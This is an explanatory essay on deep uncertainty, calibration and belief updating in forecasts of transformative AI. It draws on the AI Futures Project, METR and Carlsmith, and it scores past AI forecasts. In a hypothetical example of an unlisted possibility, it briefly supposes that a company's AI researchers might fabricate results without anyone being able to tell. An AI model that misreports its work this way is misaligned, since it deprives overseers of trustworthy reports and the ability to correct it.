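# Deep uncertainty and unanticipated developments in forecasts of transformative technology

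## What deep uncertainty and surprise mean in technology forecasting

Technology forecasting means estimating which new technologies will appear, when they will arrive and what effects they will have. Much recent work concerns transformative technology, which is technology whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Artificial intelligence is the main candidate, and some forecasters expect its effects to be even larger. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of how the next few years might go, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact within a decade than the industrial revolution had.

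People who forecast transformative technology often hold a firm view of what is coming and still expect to be surprised. For example, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Automating AI Research* that he now expects AI systems to take over AI research from end to end, and that this would lead into a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". Whether these two attitudes are consistent depends on what the forecast claims and which kind of surprise the forecaster expects.

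### What a forecast looks like

The simplest forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a certain date. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) gives a little under 30% for the full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. Such a number is a credence, the probability that expresses how strongly a person believes a claim. Forecasters with different evidence can reasonably hold different credences about the same event.

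A distribution over dates carries more information because it spreads the probability over all the years in which the event might happen. Forecasters usually summarise it with a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened, and an 80% interval, a range they think has an 80% chance of containing the true date. Intervals at 90% or 95% work the same way. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave such figures in August for the Automated Coder, their name for an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The three belong to the AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group behind *AI 2027*.

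| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

The outer columns are the ends of the 80% interval. Lifland's interval runs from two and a half years before his median to more than forty years after it. Forecasts of this sort tend to be lopsided because the event cannot happen in the past, but an obstacle could delay it for decades. The most likely year can therefore be earlier than the median. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained in a note added to their scenario that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI and that their medians were somewhat later. The forecasts also change quickly. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028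 in three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and by August it was November 2027.

None of these dates means much without a definition of the event. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) counts AI research as fully automated when the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%, a threshold she calls pretty arbitrary. She writes that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median for someone who expects the event within a few years. The gap is wider in a survey of AI researchers that Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, where the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The August dates from the AI Futures Project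 also depend on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't account for a government stepping in to slow it.

A single outcome cannot show whether 30% was a good forecast, but a set of outcomes can show whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. Parker and Risbey explain in *False Precision, Surprise and Improved Uncertainty Assessment* that if a forecaster's credences are calibrated, 70% of the statements to which she assigns a probability of 0.7 turn out true. Likewise, eight in ten of her 80% intervals contain the true value. Checking calibration requires a set of forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues find that forecasting of human-level AI lacks one.

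### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. For a fair die, one can calculate it because all six faces are equally likely. For a building that might burn down, an insurer counts fires among many similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because his decision is too unlike any other to be grouped with similar cases, so he has to make an estimate. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, as with the die and the building, and "uncertainty" for cases like the manufacturer's. The distinction matters commercially because a business that knows the distribution of losses across a large group can treat them as a fixed cost, which it cannot do for a one-off venture.

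The automation of AI research is near the manufacturer's end of the scale. Cotra points out that in every major sector of the economy, removing all the people has always cut output by 100%. Forecasters therefore have no group of past cases in which machines kept producing without people.

Such events may still have a probability worth stating, and Knight thought so too. He insisted that a businessman forms an estimate, judges how likely it is to be correct, and acts on both. He also held that the insurer and the manufacturer differ only in degree, since no two buildings are quite alike and almost every decision can be compared with something. He even allowed that when someone treats a decision as an isolated case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. So the manufacturer has a credence but no record to check it against.

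Deep uncertainty is a broader notion. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term policy, applied the term where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how the driving forces interact, the probabilities of the key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. Uncertainty can therefore be deep even when every party is sure of its own answer, because the parties may still disagree. A wide range of possible outcomes does not make uncertainty deep. A roulette ball can land in any of about three dozen pockets, but everyone agrees on the mechanism, the odds and the payout.

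Forecasts of automated AI research meet every part of the definition. Forecasters disagree, for example, about the model. In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) used deliberately conservative assumptions about computing power and algorithms and arrived at a median of late 2032. In November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. From this and other evidence, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed it down. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, started from the same METR report and named another likely driver of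 the acceleration, growth in the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, distrusts the yardstick, which is the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success. The length extrapolated from benchmark scores is 33 times what OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times Google's figure.

Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about probabilities. They use versions of the same model, but their 90% dates for the Automated Coder are forty years apart. People who accept the same forecast can also disagree because they have different values. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who weigh security risks against innovation differently. They also report that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions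 about timelines, so agreeing on definitions would resolve only part of the dispute.

### Three kinds of surprise

Suppose a forecaster gives a median date of 2030 for the automation of AI research and a 5% chance that it happens after 2045. It happens in 2046 because chip production grew slowly and better algorithms came late, both within the range the forecaster's model had treated as possible. This is a surprise within the model, meaning an outcome the forecast allowed for but gave a low probability. The surprise alone is no reason to change the model, because events with a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty.

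Now suppose the milestone arrives in the same year for a different reason. The model extrapolated how much AI speeds up programming, but research was delayed because it needed data that only slow experiments could supply. This is a model failure, which means the forecast went wrong because the theory, model or calculation behind it was wrong. Forecasters can't distinguish a model failure from bad luck by the date alone. A wrong model can even give the right date, in which case the error becomes apparent only when the forecaster relies on the same model to predict what happens next.

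An unlisted possibility is a relevant possibility that the forecaster has not thought of or has left out. Any example is imperfect, because naming a possibility puts it on a list. But by 2030, the leading company might have systems that appear able to do all its research, with nobody able to tell whether their results are honest. The company might keep its human researchers for this reason, while outsiders argue for years over whether the milestone has passed. A forecaster who had considered only a range of dates and "never" would not have listed this outcome. Halstead came close to it in the August update from the AI Futures Project, where he thought it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" (roughly, whether AI systems reason soundly and do what their developers intend) would be the bottleneck for automated coding. He put it among the factors that the group's model did not consider.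 Knight also allowed for such events. After listing five ways in which people differ in dealing with uncertainty, he added occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement.

Parker and Risbey, writing mainly about climate science, use "surprise" more narrowly, to mean behaviour of a complex system that researchers either did not foresee at all or judged exceedingly unlikely because their analysis omitted the processes behind it. This definition excludes unlikely outcomes to which a sound model correctly assigned a low probability.

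Real cases are harder to classify than invented ones. The AI Futures Project took METR's November report to imply that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the group's model-based distributions had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%. Lifland and colleagues responded in two ways. First, they treated the result as a surprise within the model. They kept the model, discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimates, and checked when the rest reached the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The median was February 2027 when the 1.7-fold speed-up was the only filter. Second, they drew up hypotheses about why the model had been wrong, but could not settle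 on one.

A result with a low probability under a model is some evidence that the model has failed. For example, someone might be 80% sure that the model is sound, and think a speed-up this large has a 4% chance if it is sound and a 30% chance if it is not (the 80% and the 30% are invented for illustration). Seeing such a speed-up should lower their confidence in the model to 0.8 × 0.04 / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30), or about 35%.

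### Widening the interval

Forecasters who expect surprises commonly widen their intervals. This deals with surprises within the model, since the range now includes dates it used to exclude.

Widening a forecast's interval only partly protects against model failure. In August, Halstead thought the model's probabilities for the Automated Coder were too confident, and he cut them from 70% to 60% for arrival by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% for arrival by January 2035. According to the AI Futures Project update, Lifland also moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. Both men shifted probability toward later dates, but the next large piece of evidence pointed toward earlier ones. Anyone who widens an interval has to guess which way the model errs. Even if the wider interval includes the right date, the forecaster still has the wrong account of how the development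 came about, and therefore poor expectations about how fast AI will improve afterwards.

An interval also depends on the assumptions used to compute it. METR estimated that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that when METR recalculated under other assumptions, including ones about the difficulty of the test questions, the results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The original interval excluded 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration.

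Widening a forecast's range cannot account for possibilities the forecast doesn't list. Moving the far end of a range from 2050 to 2150 adds a century of dates, but no other kind of outcome. Reliability Ensemble Averaging, a climate method that Parker and Risbey describe, has a similar defect because it assigns zero probability to any interval of change that no model in the study predicts. A catch-all entry such as "something else" at least reserves some probability for what isn't listed.

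### When specialists knew and forecasters did not

The categories are hardest to apply to an event that some specialists had described but no forecast included. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* gives a historical example. Scientists discovered in the 19th century that human activity could change the climate through the greenhouse effect. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people saw imported coal as a viable alternative, but climate effects played no part in the decision. Hydropower was arguably the right choice, but the decision-makers were unaware of one of the best reasons for it.

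In 1904, greenhouse warming was an unlisted possibility for some people but not for others. Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility only if that person could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this test, the Icelandic decision-makers were unaware of greenhouse warming, but a scientist who knew the research was aware of it. Parker and Risbey likewise hold that the risk of surprise can differ between people and can change for one person over time. Warming was therefore an unlisted possibility for any forecast that omitted it, even if scientists elsewhere knew about it. If a forecaster had included warming but badly underestimated its strength, that would have been a model failure instead.

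Unlike an event that nobody has conceived, the Icelandic case involved a possibility that people could easily have learned about. A talk with the right scientist might have been enough to produce awareness growth, which means coming to consider a possibility that one had not considered before. Nobody could have learned about the electron this way before the late 19th century, because physicists did not yet have the concept.

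The same relativity applies to the AI forecasts of August 2026. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project know that a government might slow development, and they state that their dates assume it won't, so a slowdown would not surprise them. Someone who copies the dates into a plan without that condition has a forecast that omits the possibility.

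## How a confident forecaster can coherently expect to be surprised

Daniel Kokotajlo is known for predicting early dates, but the distributions he publishes are wide. Earlier in 2026 he gave one for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Toby Ord includes it in *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay where he argues that most people should be similarly unsure. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

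Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more confident about the outcome. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that smarter-than-human AI is lethally dangerous but that they can't say when it will arrive. They compare themselves to Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw the nuclear chain reaction. When Szilard warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have told them that the first one would be ready to test in six years.

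In a statement that Anthropic published around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". A year later he gave a 90% chance of it arriving within ten years, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. "Almost certainly" has no exact numerical meaning, but if he meant 95% by 2030, his earlier forecast implied at least 95% by 2036, and he had since become less confident.

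### Whether, when and how

A forecast that something will happen covers every possible date and route, so it can be very likely to be right even if each date and each route is unlikely. Someone could be 95% sure that human-level AI will arrive this century without putting more than 5% on any single year.

In January 2026, after several newspapers had reported 2027 as its firm prediction, the AI Futures Project wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that somebody will eventually build superintelligence and might do so soon, but that it was "highly uncertain" about when. Amodei is confident about the technology but less so about when it will bring in revenue. Fortune (2026) reported that he thought the country of geniuses could exist within one or two years, but did not know how many more years it would take for trillions of dollars in revenue to follow.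 He gave this uncertainty as his reason for spending less on computing power than his technical forecast might suggest, because a slight miscalculation could ruin the company.

Forecasters have the least reason to be confident about how something will happen. *AI 2027* tells a detailed story, including what goal its AI ends up with. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland put the chance of that goal at maybe 10% or 20%, and said that an AI's exact goal is so hard to predict that any specific answer will be unlikely. A story also becomes less likely with each uncertain step. If it has ten independent steps, each 80% likely, the chance that all of them happen is about 11%. A forecaster who tells such a story should expect to get something wrong, but may still be right about the ending if other routes lead to it.

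Critics can challenge Yudkowsky and Soares on that last condition. If nearly every way of building smarter-than-human AI leads to disaster, not knowing which one developers will use hardly weakens their conclusion, but if the result depends on how developers train the systems, uncertainty about the training makes the outcome uncertain too. The comparison with Szilard can't settle this. It shows that a person can foresee a technology without being able to date it, but Yudkowsky and Soares picked Szilard because he turned out to be right. People who expected technologies that never came would illustrate the same state of mind. An undated forecast is also hard to score, because the predicted event could always still happen later.

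### Why a calibrated forecaster expects misses

A calibrated forecaster who gives twenty 90% intervals should expect two misses. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all twenty intervals contain the true value is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one miss is about 88%. She can therefore coherently be 90% confident in each interval while expecting at least one to miss.

Five or more misses on twenty independent questions would be a reason to call her overconfident, since a calibrated forecaster misses that many only about 4% of the time. No misses in a hundred would suggest that her intervals are too wide.

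Forecasts about AI are rarely independent, though. Suppose she uses one model to estimate the dates of automated coding, automated research and superhuman AI. If the model's rate of progress is too slow, all three dates will tend to be too late. She should still expect two misses in twenty on average, but they will cluster. In the extreme case, she has a 90% chance of getting all twenty right and a 10% chance of getting all twenty wrong. A perfect record on closely related questions is therefore weaker evidence of calibration than one would expect from the number of questions.

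### Conservation of expected evidence

A confident forecaster can coherently expect to be wrong about something. It is harder to see how she can expect to change her mind about a particular claim. If she thinks next year's evidence will make her more confident in that claim, it seems she should be more confident already.

Probability theory has a rule for this, conservation of expected evidence. Today's credence must equal the average of the credences she expects to hold later, with each one weighted by how likely she thinks she is to end up there. Suppose she gives 30% to the claim that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028. A report is due, and she thinks there is a 25% chance that it will be alarming enough to raise her to 60%. Her credence in the remaining 75% of cases, c, then has to satisfy

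0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × c = 30%

so c is 20%. The rule holds because her 30% is made up of two parts. There is a 15% chance that the report is alarming and the claim is true (0.25 × 0.60), and a 15% chance that the report is dull and the claim is true anyway (0.75 × 0.20).

Under this rule, she can still predict whether her credence will rise or fall. In this example, she is 75% sure that it will fall. She has no reason to lower it in advance, because the less likely rise would be three times as large.

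But she can't think it more than 50% likely that her credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Otherwise her expected future credence would exceed her present credence even if her credence fell to zero in every other outcome.

Kokotajlo's recent change of mind was within these limits. The distribution in Forethought's essay gave a 28% chance that AI matching top experts would arrive during the current American presidential term, which ends in January 2029. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reported that by late November Kokotajlo put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%. The two milestones are similar, if not identical. Someone who gives an event a 28% chance can coherently give up to a 56% chance that they will later raise their estimate to 50%, so the size of the revision is not evidence of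 a mistake. By the standards of his own model, the METR report that prompted much of the revision was more surprising than the revision itself. Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo in the conversation Patel hosted, gave the same development a chance of around 20%. By the same arithmetic, Erdil can coherently give at most a 40% chance that his estimate will ever reach 50%.

The rule applies to credences in a fixed claim, such as the claim that the event will happen by the end of 2028. Median dates behave differently, because each year without the event rules out the earliest dates and pushes the median later. Kokotajlo's distribution from earlier in the year had its median in 2030. If that date had passed with no such AI and no other news, his new median would have been about 2036. In 2026 he could already have predicted that shift, but it would not have been a reason to move his median later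 in advance.

### How much a credence should move

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) works out how much a coherent person should expect to change her mind. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in her credence, p. It measures uncertainty as p(1−p), which is largest at 50% and zero when she is certain either way. The paper shows that the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

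The forecaster waiting for the report can check this.

| Report | Chance | New credence | Squared change | New p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 25% | 60% | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Dull | 75% | 20% | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Weighted average | | 30% | 0.03 | 0.18 |

Her uncertainty starts at 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. She expects it to fall to 0.18, and the difference of 0.03 equals the movement she expects.

The equality follows from conservation of expected evidence. If her credence goes from p to q, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). She already knows p, and p − q averages zero, so the expression averages zero.

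A forecaster has no uncertainty left once she learns the answer to a question, so the total movement she should expect in her forecast, measured as the sum of its squared changes, is p(1−p), where p is her probability today. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a person who wants to know if two coin tosses will both be heads. She starts at 25%. If the first coin is tails, she drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, for a movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

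This fixes the expected total, but the evidence can arrive in very different patterns. In Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, the forecaster starts at 50% on whether AI will destroy humanity and moves one percentage point at a time. Each step contributes 0.0001 to a total of 0.25, so she should expect to take 2,500 steps. If the evidence comes in evenly over ten years, that is almost five a week. Lawrence Chan replied with a case in which nothing informative happens until either the catastrophe occurs or the ten years run out. Her credence would then usually drift down by about a tenth of a point a week, and the only large change would be a jump to certainty at the end. Kwa and Chan agreed that both patterns are coherent. Kwa thought that AI provides enough news for frequent small revisions, while Chan was unsure that this holds for most people. A forecaster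 whose credence barely moves for a year may have received little evidence that year.

New evidence can also increase uncertainty. The alarming report in the table would raise it from 0.21 to 0.24. A reader of the AI Futures Project asked if another year of data should narrow its forecast range for automated coding. One of the forecasters answered that the range should narrow in expectation, "or else we're messing something up", but could easily widen. Evidence for later dates would spread the probability over more years, and computing power and staff would also grow more slowly in those years. In August, before METR's November report, Lifland and colleagues reported that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

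### Carlsmith's argument for worrying now

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied conservation of expected evidence to fear of AI in 2023, after the release of GPT-4 alarmed many people who hadn't been worried before. He thought many of them could have predicted their alarm.

1. You expect to see AI that is much more capable than today's.
2. When you see it up close, you will think a catastrophe more likely than you do now.
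3. Your judgement at that point will be better than your present one, because you will have more to go on.
4. The chance that you will instead become less worried is too small, or the drop too slight, to balance this out.
5. Your present credence should equal the average of the credences you expect to hold later.

It follows that you should be more worried already. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that a coming model will be frighteningly capable. This person puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, or 18% overall. But if encountering such a model would raise that 20% to 50%, the overall estimate should already be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%.

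He had made a similar mistake himself. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would develop the relevant systems by then at 65%. Together these estimates implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% once the systems existed. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that when faced with machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

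The argument also works in the other direction. A person who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe can give at most a 1% chance that her estimate will ever fall to 99%. If she can easily imagine a few encouraging research results lowering it that far, she is too pessimistic now.

A forecaster can expect to become somewhat more worried without breaking the rule. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river that probably has a waterfall ahead, and probably a small one. Similarly, suppose someone gives an 80% chance that advanced AI will arrive and a 10% chance that it will be catastrophic if it does. Her overall probability of catastrophe is 8%. She should be 80% sure that this will rise to 10% when the AI arrives, before anyone knows how it will turn out. The AI's arrival alone wouldn't justify a jump to 50%. She would also have to learn something she had thought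 unlikely.

### A gut reaction is not always evidence

Someone with a fear of flying knows that he will think a crash much more likely once he is on board. He shouldn't raise his estimate today, because the fear isn't evidence about the aircraft. Step 3 of Carlsmith's argument fails in this case, and a sceptic can argue that it also fails for fear of a very capable AI. Carlsmith concedes that this is a matter of judgement, but says that he generally trusts his future self more because that self will have seen more.

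If a person predicts that she will be at 50% after seeing exactly what she already expects to see, her present view conflicts with her predicted reaction. She can raise her credence today, or she can decide today that the later reaction will be an overreaction and plan to discount it. The rule does not determine which she should do, so she has to ask what the encounter would teach her. It might add no new facts and still show that she had never seriously thought about what such a system could do, in which case her present figure is careless. If it would only provoke an emotional reaction, she should keep her present figure.

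The same dispute arose in November 2026, when many people moved their forecasts earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought much of this looked like people making up for earlier failures to update. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace of development, and he asked what anyone had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to say. The criticism is fair to anyone who would have predicted the report's contents in October, since their forecast should already have reflected them. It is less fair to the AI Futures Project, whose model had given the result a very low probability, so that by its own forecast the project had learned something. Mowshowitz could reply that the model should have given more weight to the companies' statements. He also worried that some people were now overreacting and treating superintelligence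 in 2027 as the baseline. His own estimate for an AI that could take over AI research that year was under 50%, though not far under.

### Surprises that the average leaves out

Conservation of expected evidence assumes a fixed list of possibilities. The forecaster at 30% considered an alarming report and a dull one. Suppose instead there is no report, because the company has discovered that it can't tell whether its AI researchers are fabricating results. Her average didn't include this possibility, so the rule doesn't determine how much she should change her forecast.

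If she adds a catch-all to the list with, say, a 10% chance, she also needs an expected credence for it, and she can't work one out for a development she hasn't imagined. If she has no idea which way it would push her, the natural figure is her present 30%, so the catch-all doesn't change her forecast. She therefore has reason to adjust for unlisted surprises only if she has grounds to think they tend to push her credence in a particular direction. A commenter on Kwa's post made a related complaint about frequent small revisions, writing that much of a long-range credence rests on unknown unknowns, and that nobody can update on those until something turns them into known ones.

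Philosophers have proposed ways to extend the rule to awareness growth. Carlsmith's argument mostly doesn't need them, because nearly everyone already considers more capable AI a possibility. The objection matters more for someone who expects to be astonished in a way she can't specify. She may well be right, and her current credences can still be the best she has.

### What a run of revisions can show

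Yudkowsky and Soares point to the forecasting site Metaculus, where the community's date for the first truly general AI moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Kokotajlo's median also moved earlier, according to the AI Futures Project's records, from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 in November 2020, 2029 in 2021 and 2027 by the end of 2022. A forecaster whose estimates keep moving in one direction appears to be ignoring something she could have predicted.

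A forecaster who keeps revising her forecast in the same direction may be biased, but the run alone does not prove it. If each revision is as likely to be earlier as later, four in a row will point the same way one time in eight. Among many forecasters, some will have longer runs by chance. Forecasters who revise at the same time may also be responding to the same news, so their revisions do not count as separate errors.

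Runs look worse in hindsight. In the worked example, suppose AI did automate AI research by the end of 2028. Half of the cases in which that happens have an alarming report and half have a dull one, so the forecaster's average credence across those cases rises from 30% to 40% after the report. Coherent forecasters of events that do happen will thus tend to move upward along the way, and people will later ask why they didn't start higher, even though they couldn't have known beforehand that the event would happen.

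Kokotajlo's median also stopped moving earlier. It moved later, to 2028, in February 2025 and reached December 2030 by January 2026. By April it had moved earlier again, and the AI Futures Project announced the change by writing, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Anyone who had extrapolated the trend in late 2022 to predict 2025 would have been too early.

Augenblick and Rabin show that one person's record can establish little about whether she is coherent. For any series of expected values, such as the expected rate of inflation next quarter, they can construct a situation in which a coherent person would very probably produce that series. Median dates are even less constrained, since they can drift predictably. Probabilities are easier to test because they must lie between zero and one, but rejecting coherence still takes a lot of movement. For someone who starts at 50%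 on a single question, observers can reject coherence at the 95% level if her movement exceeds 2.69, which is about 67 swings of 20 percentage points each. No single sequence of very small changes is enough to reject coherence.

The test becomes useful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their credences moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty could justify. People whose credences moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others, so this appears to be a stable trait. On the betting exchange Betfair, price movement came close to matching the fall in uncertainty once the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

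People who overreact to news, or forget what they knew before it, would tend to show excess movement in their forecasts. Carlsmith has nearly the opposite worry, that people underreact to developments they can see coming and then have to catch up. People could do both, because news about an election or a border dispute is vivid and easy to overweight, while a forecast of superhuman AI stays abstract until there is something to look at. We can't tell from the geopolitical data whether people underreact in this way, because the questions resolved within a few years and concerned familiar kinds of events.

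## How often technology forecasters have been surprised

Forecasts about AI itself have begun to resolve, and they partly support Carlsmith's worry that people underreact to developments they can see coming. Most of the groups that researchers have scored since 2021 expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. But some people who expected very fast progress overestimated it, and forecasters who were about right on the technology were often wrong on revenue or politics.

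### Forecasts that were too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Some were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasting, and others were experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. Both groups did badly on four questions about how capable AI would be. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes, as reported in the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

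| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary-school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance. If the four outcomes had been independent, their forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But better general reasoning in language models would raise all four scores together. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four was also 2.3%, and the four misses count as one.

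An earlier series of contests had similar results. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters both put too little probability on the high scores that followed, and that on tests such as MATH the results fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, and superforecasters recruited through the platform Hypermind were the furthest off. By the second year the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. Steinhardt took part of his evidence from the 2022 tournament, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

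Later forecasts were too slow as well. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who assumed company leaders' six-month promises would take six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

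Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. His predictions on both questions were higher than those of most of the panel.

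He gives two reasons for these misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know if the faster trend would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how scores grow. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score rises from 10% to 20% in the same time it takes to rise from 2% to 4%, but his intuition had been closer to 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

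The largest errors concerned research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand published AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI agents at OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, an estimate he calls "woefully off". He had thought that answering hard questions with known solutions might be much easier than finding new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee the advance, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

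Todd's comparison is biased toward showing underestimates, because he published it in October and many of the forecasts were for the end of December. A forecast that is too low can be proven wrong before its deadline, as his FrontierMath figure was, but one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the deadline passes. He suspects that his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 was too high, but this couldn't yet be confirmed. The errors on FrontierMath and the Millennium problems were large enough that this bias is unlikely to explain the whole result.

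### Forecasts that were too fast

When Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027*, they expected more from AI than almost anyone, and progress has been slower than they predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the rate of change in each quantity the scenario forecast for 2025 with the predicted rate. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, developments that take ten months in the scenario would take about fifteen. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75%, and Todd gives a range of 70% to 90%.

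The individual results vary a lot:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025. In the scenario, leading companies got there in June.
- The length of coding task that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of the central path in the group's original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

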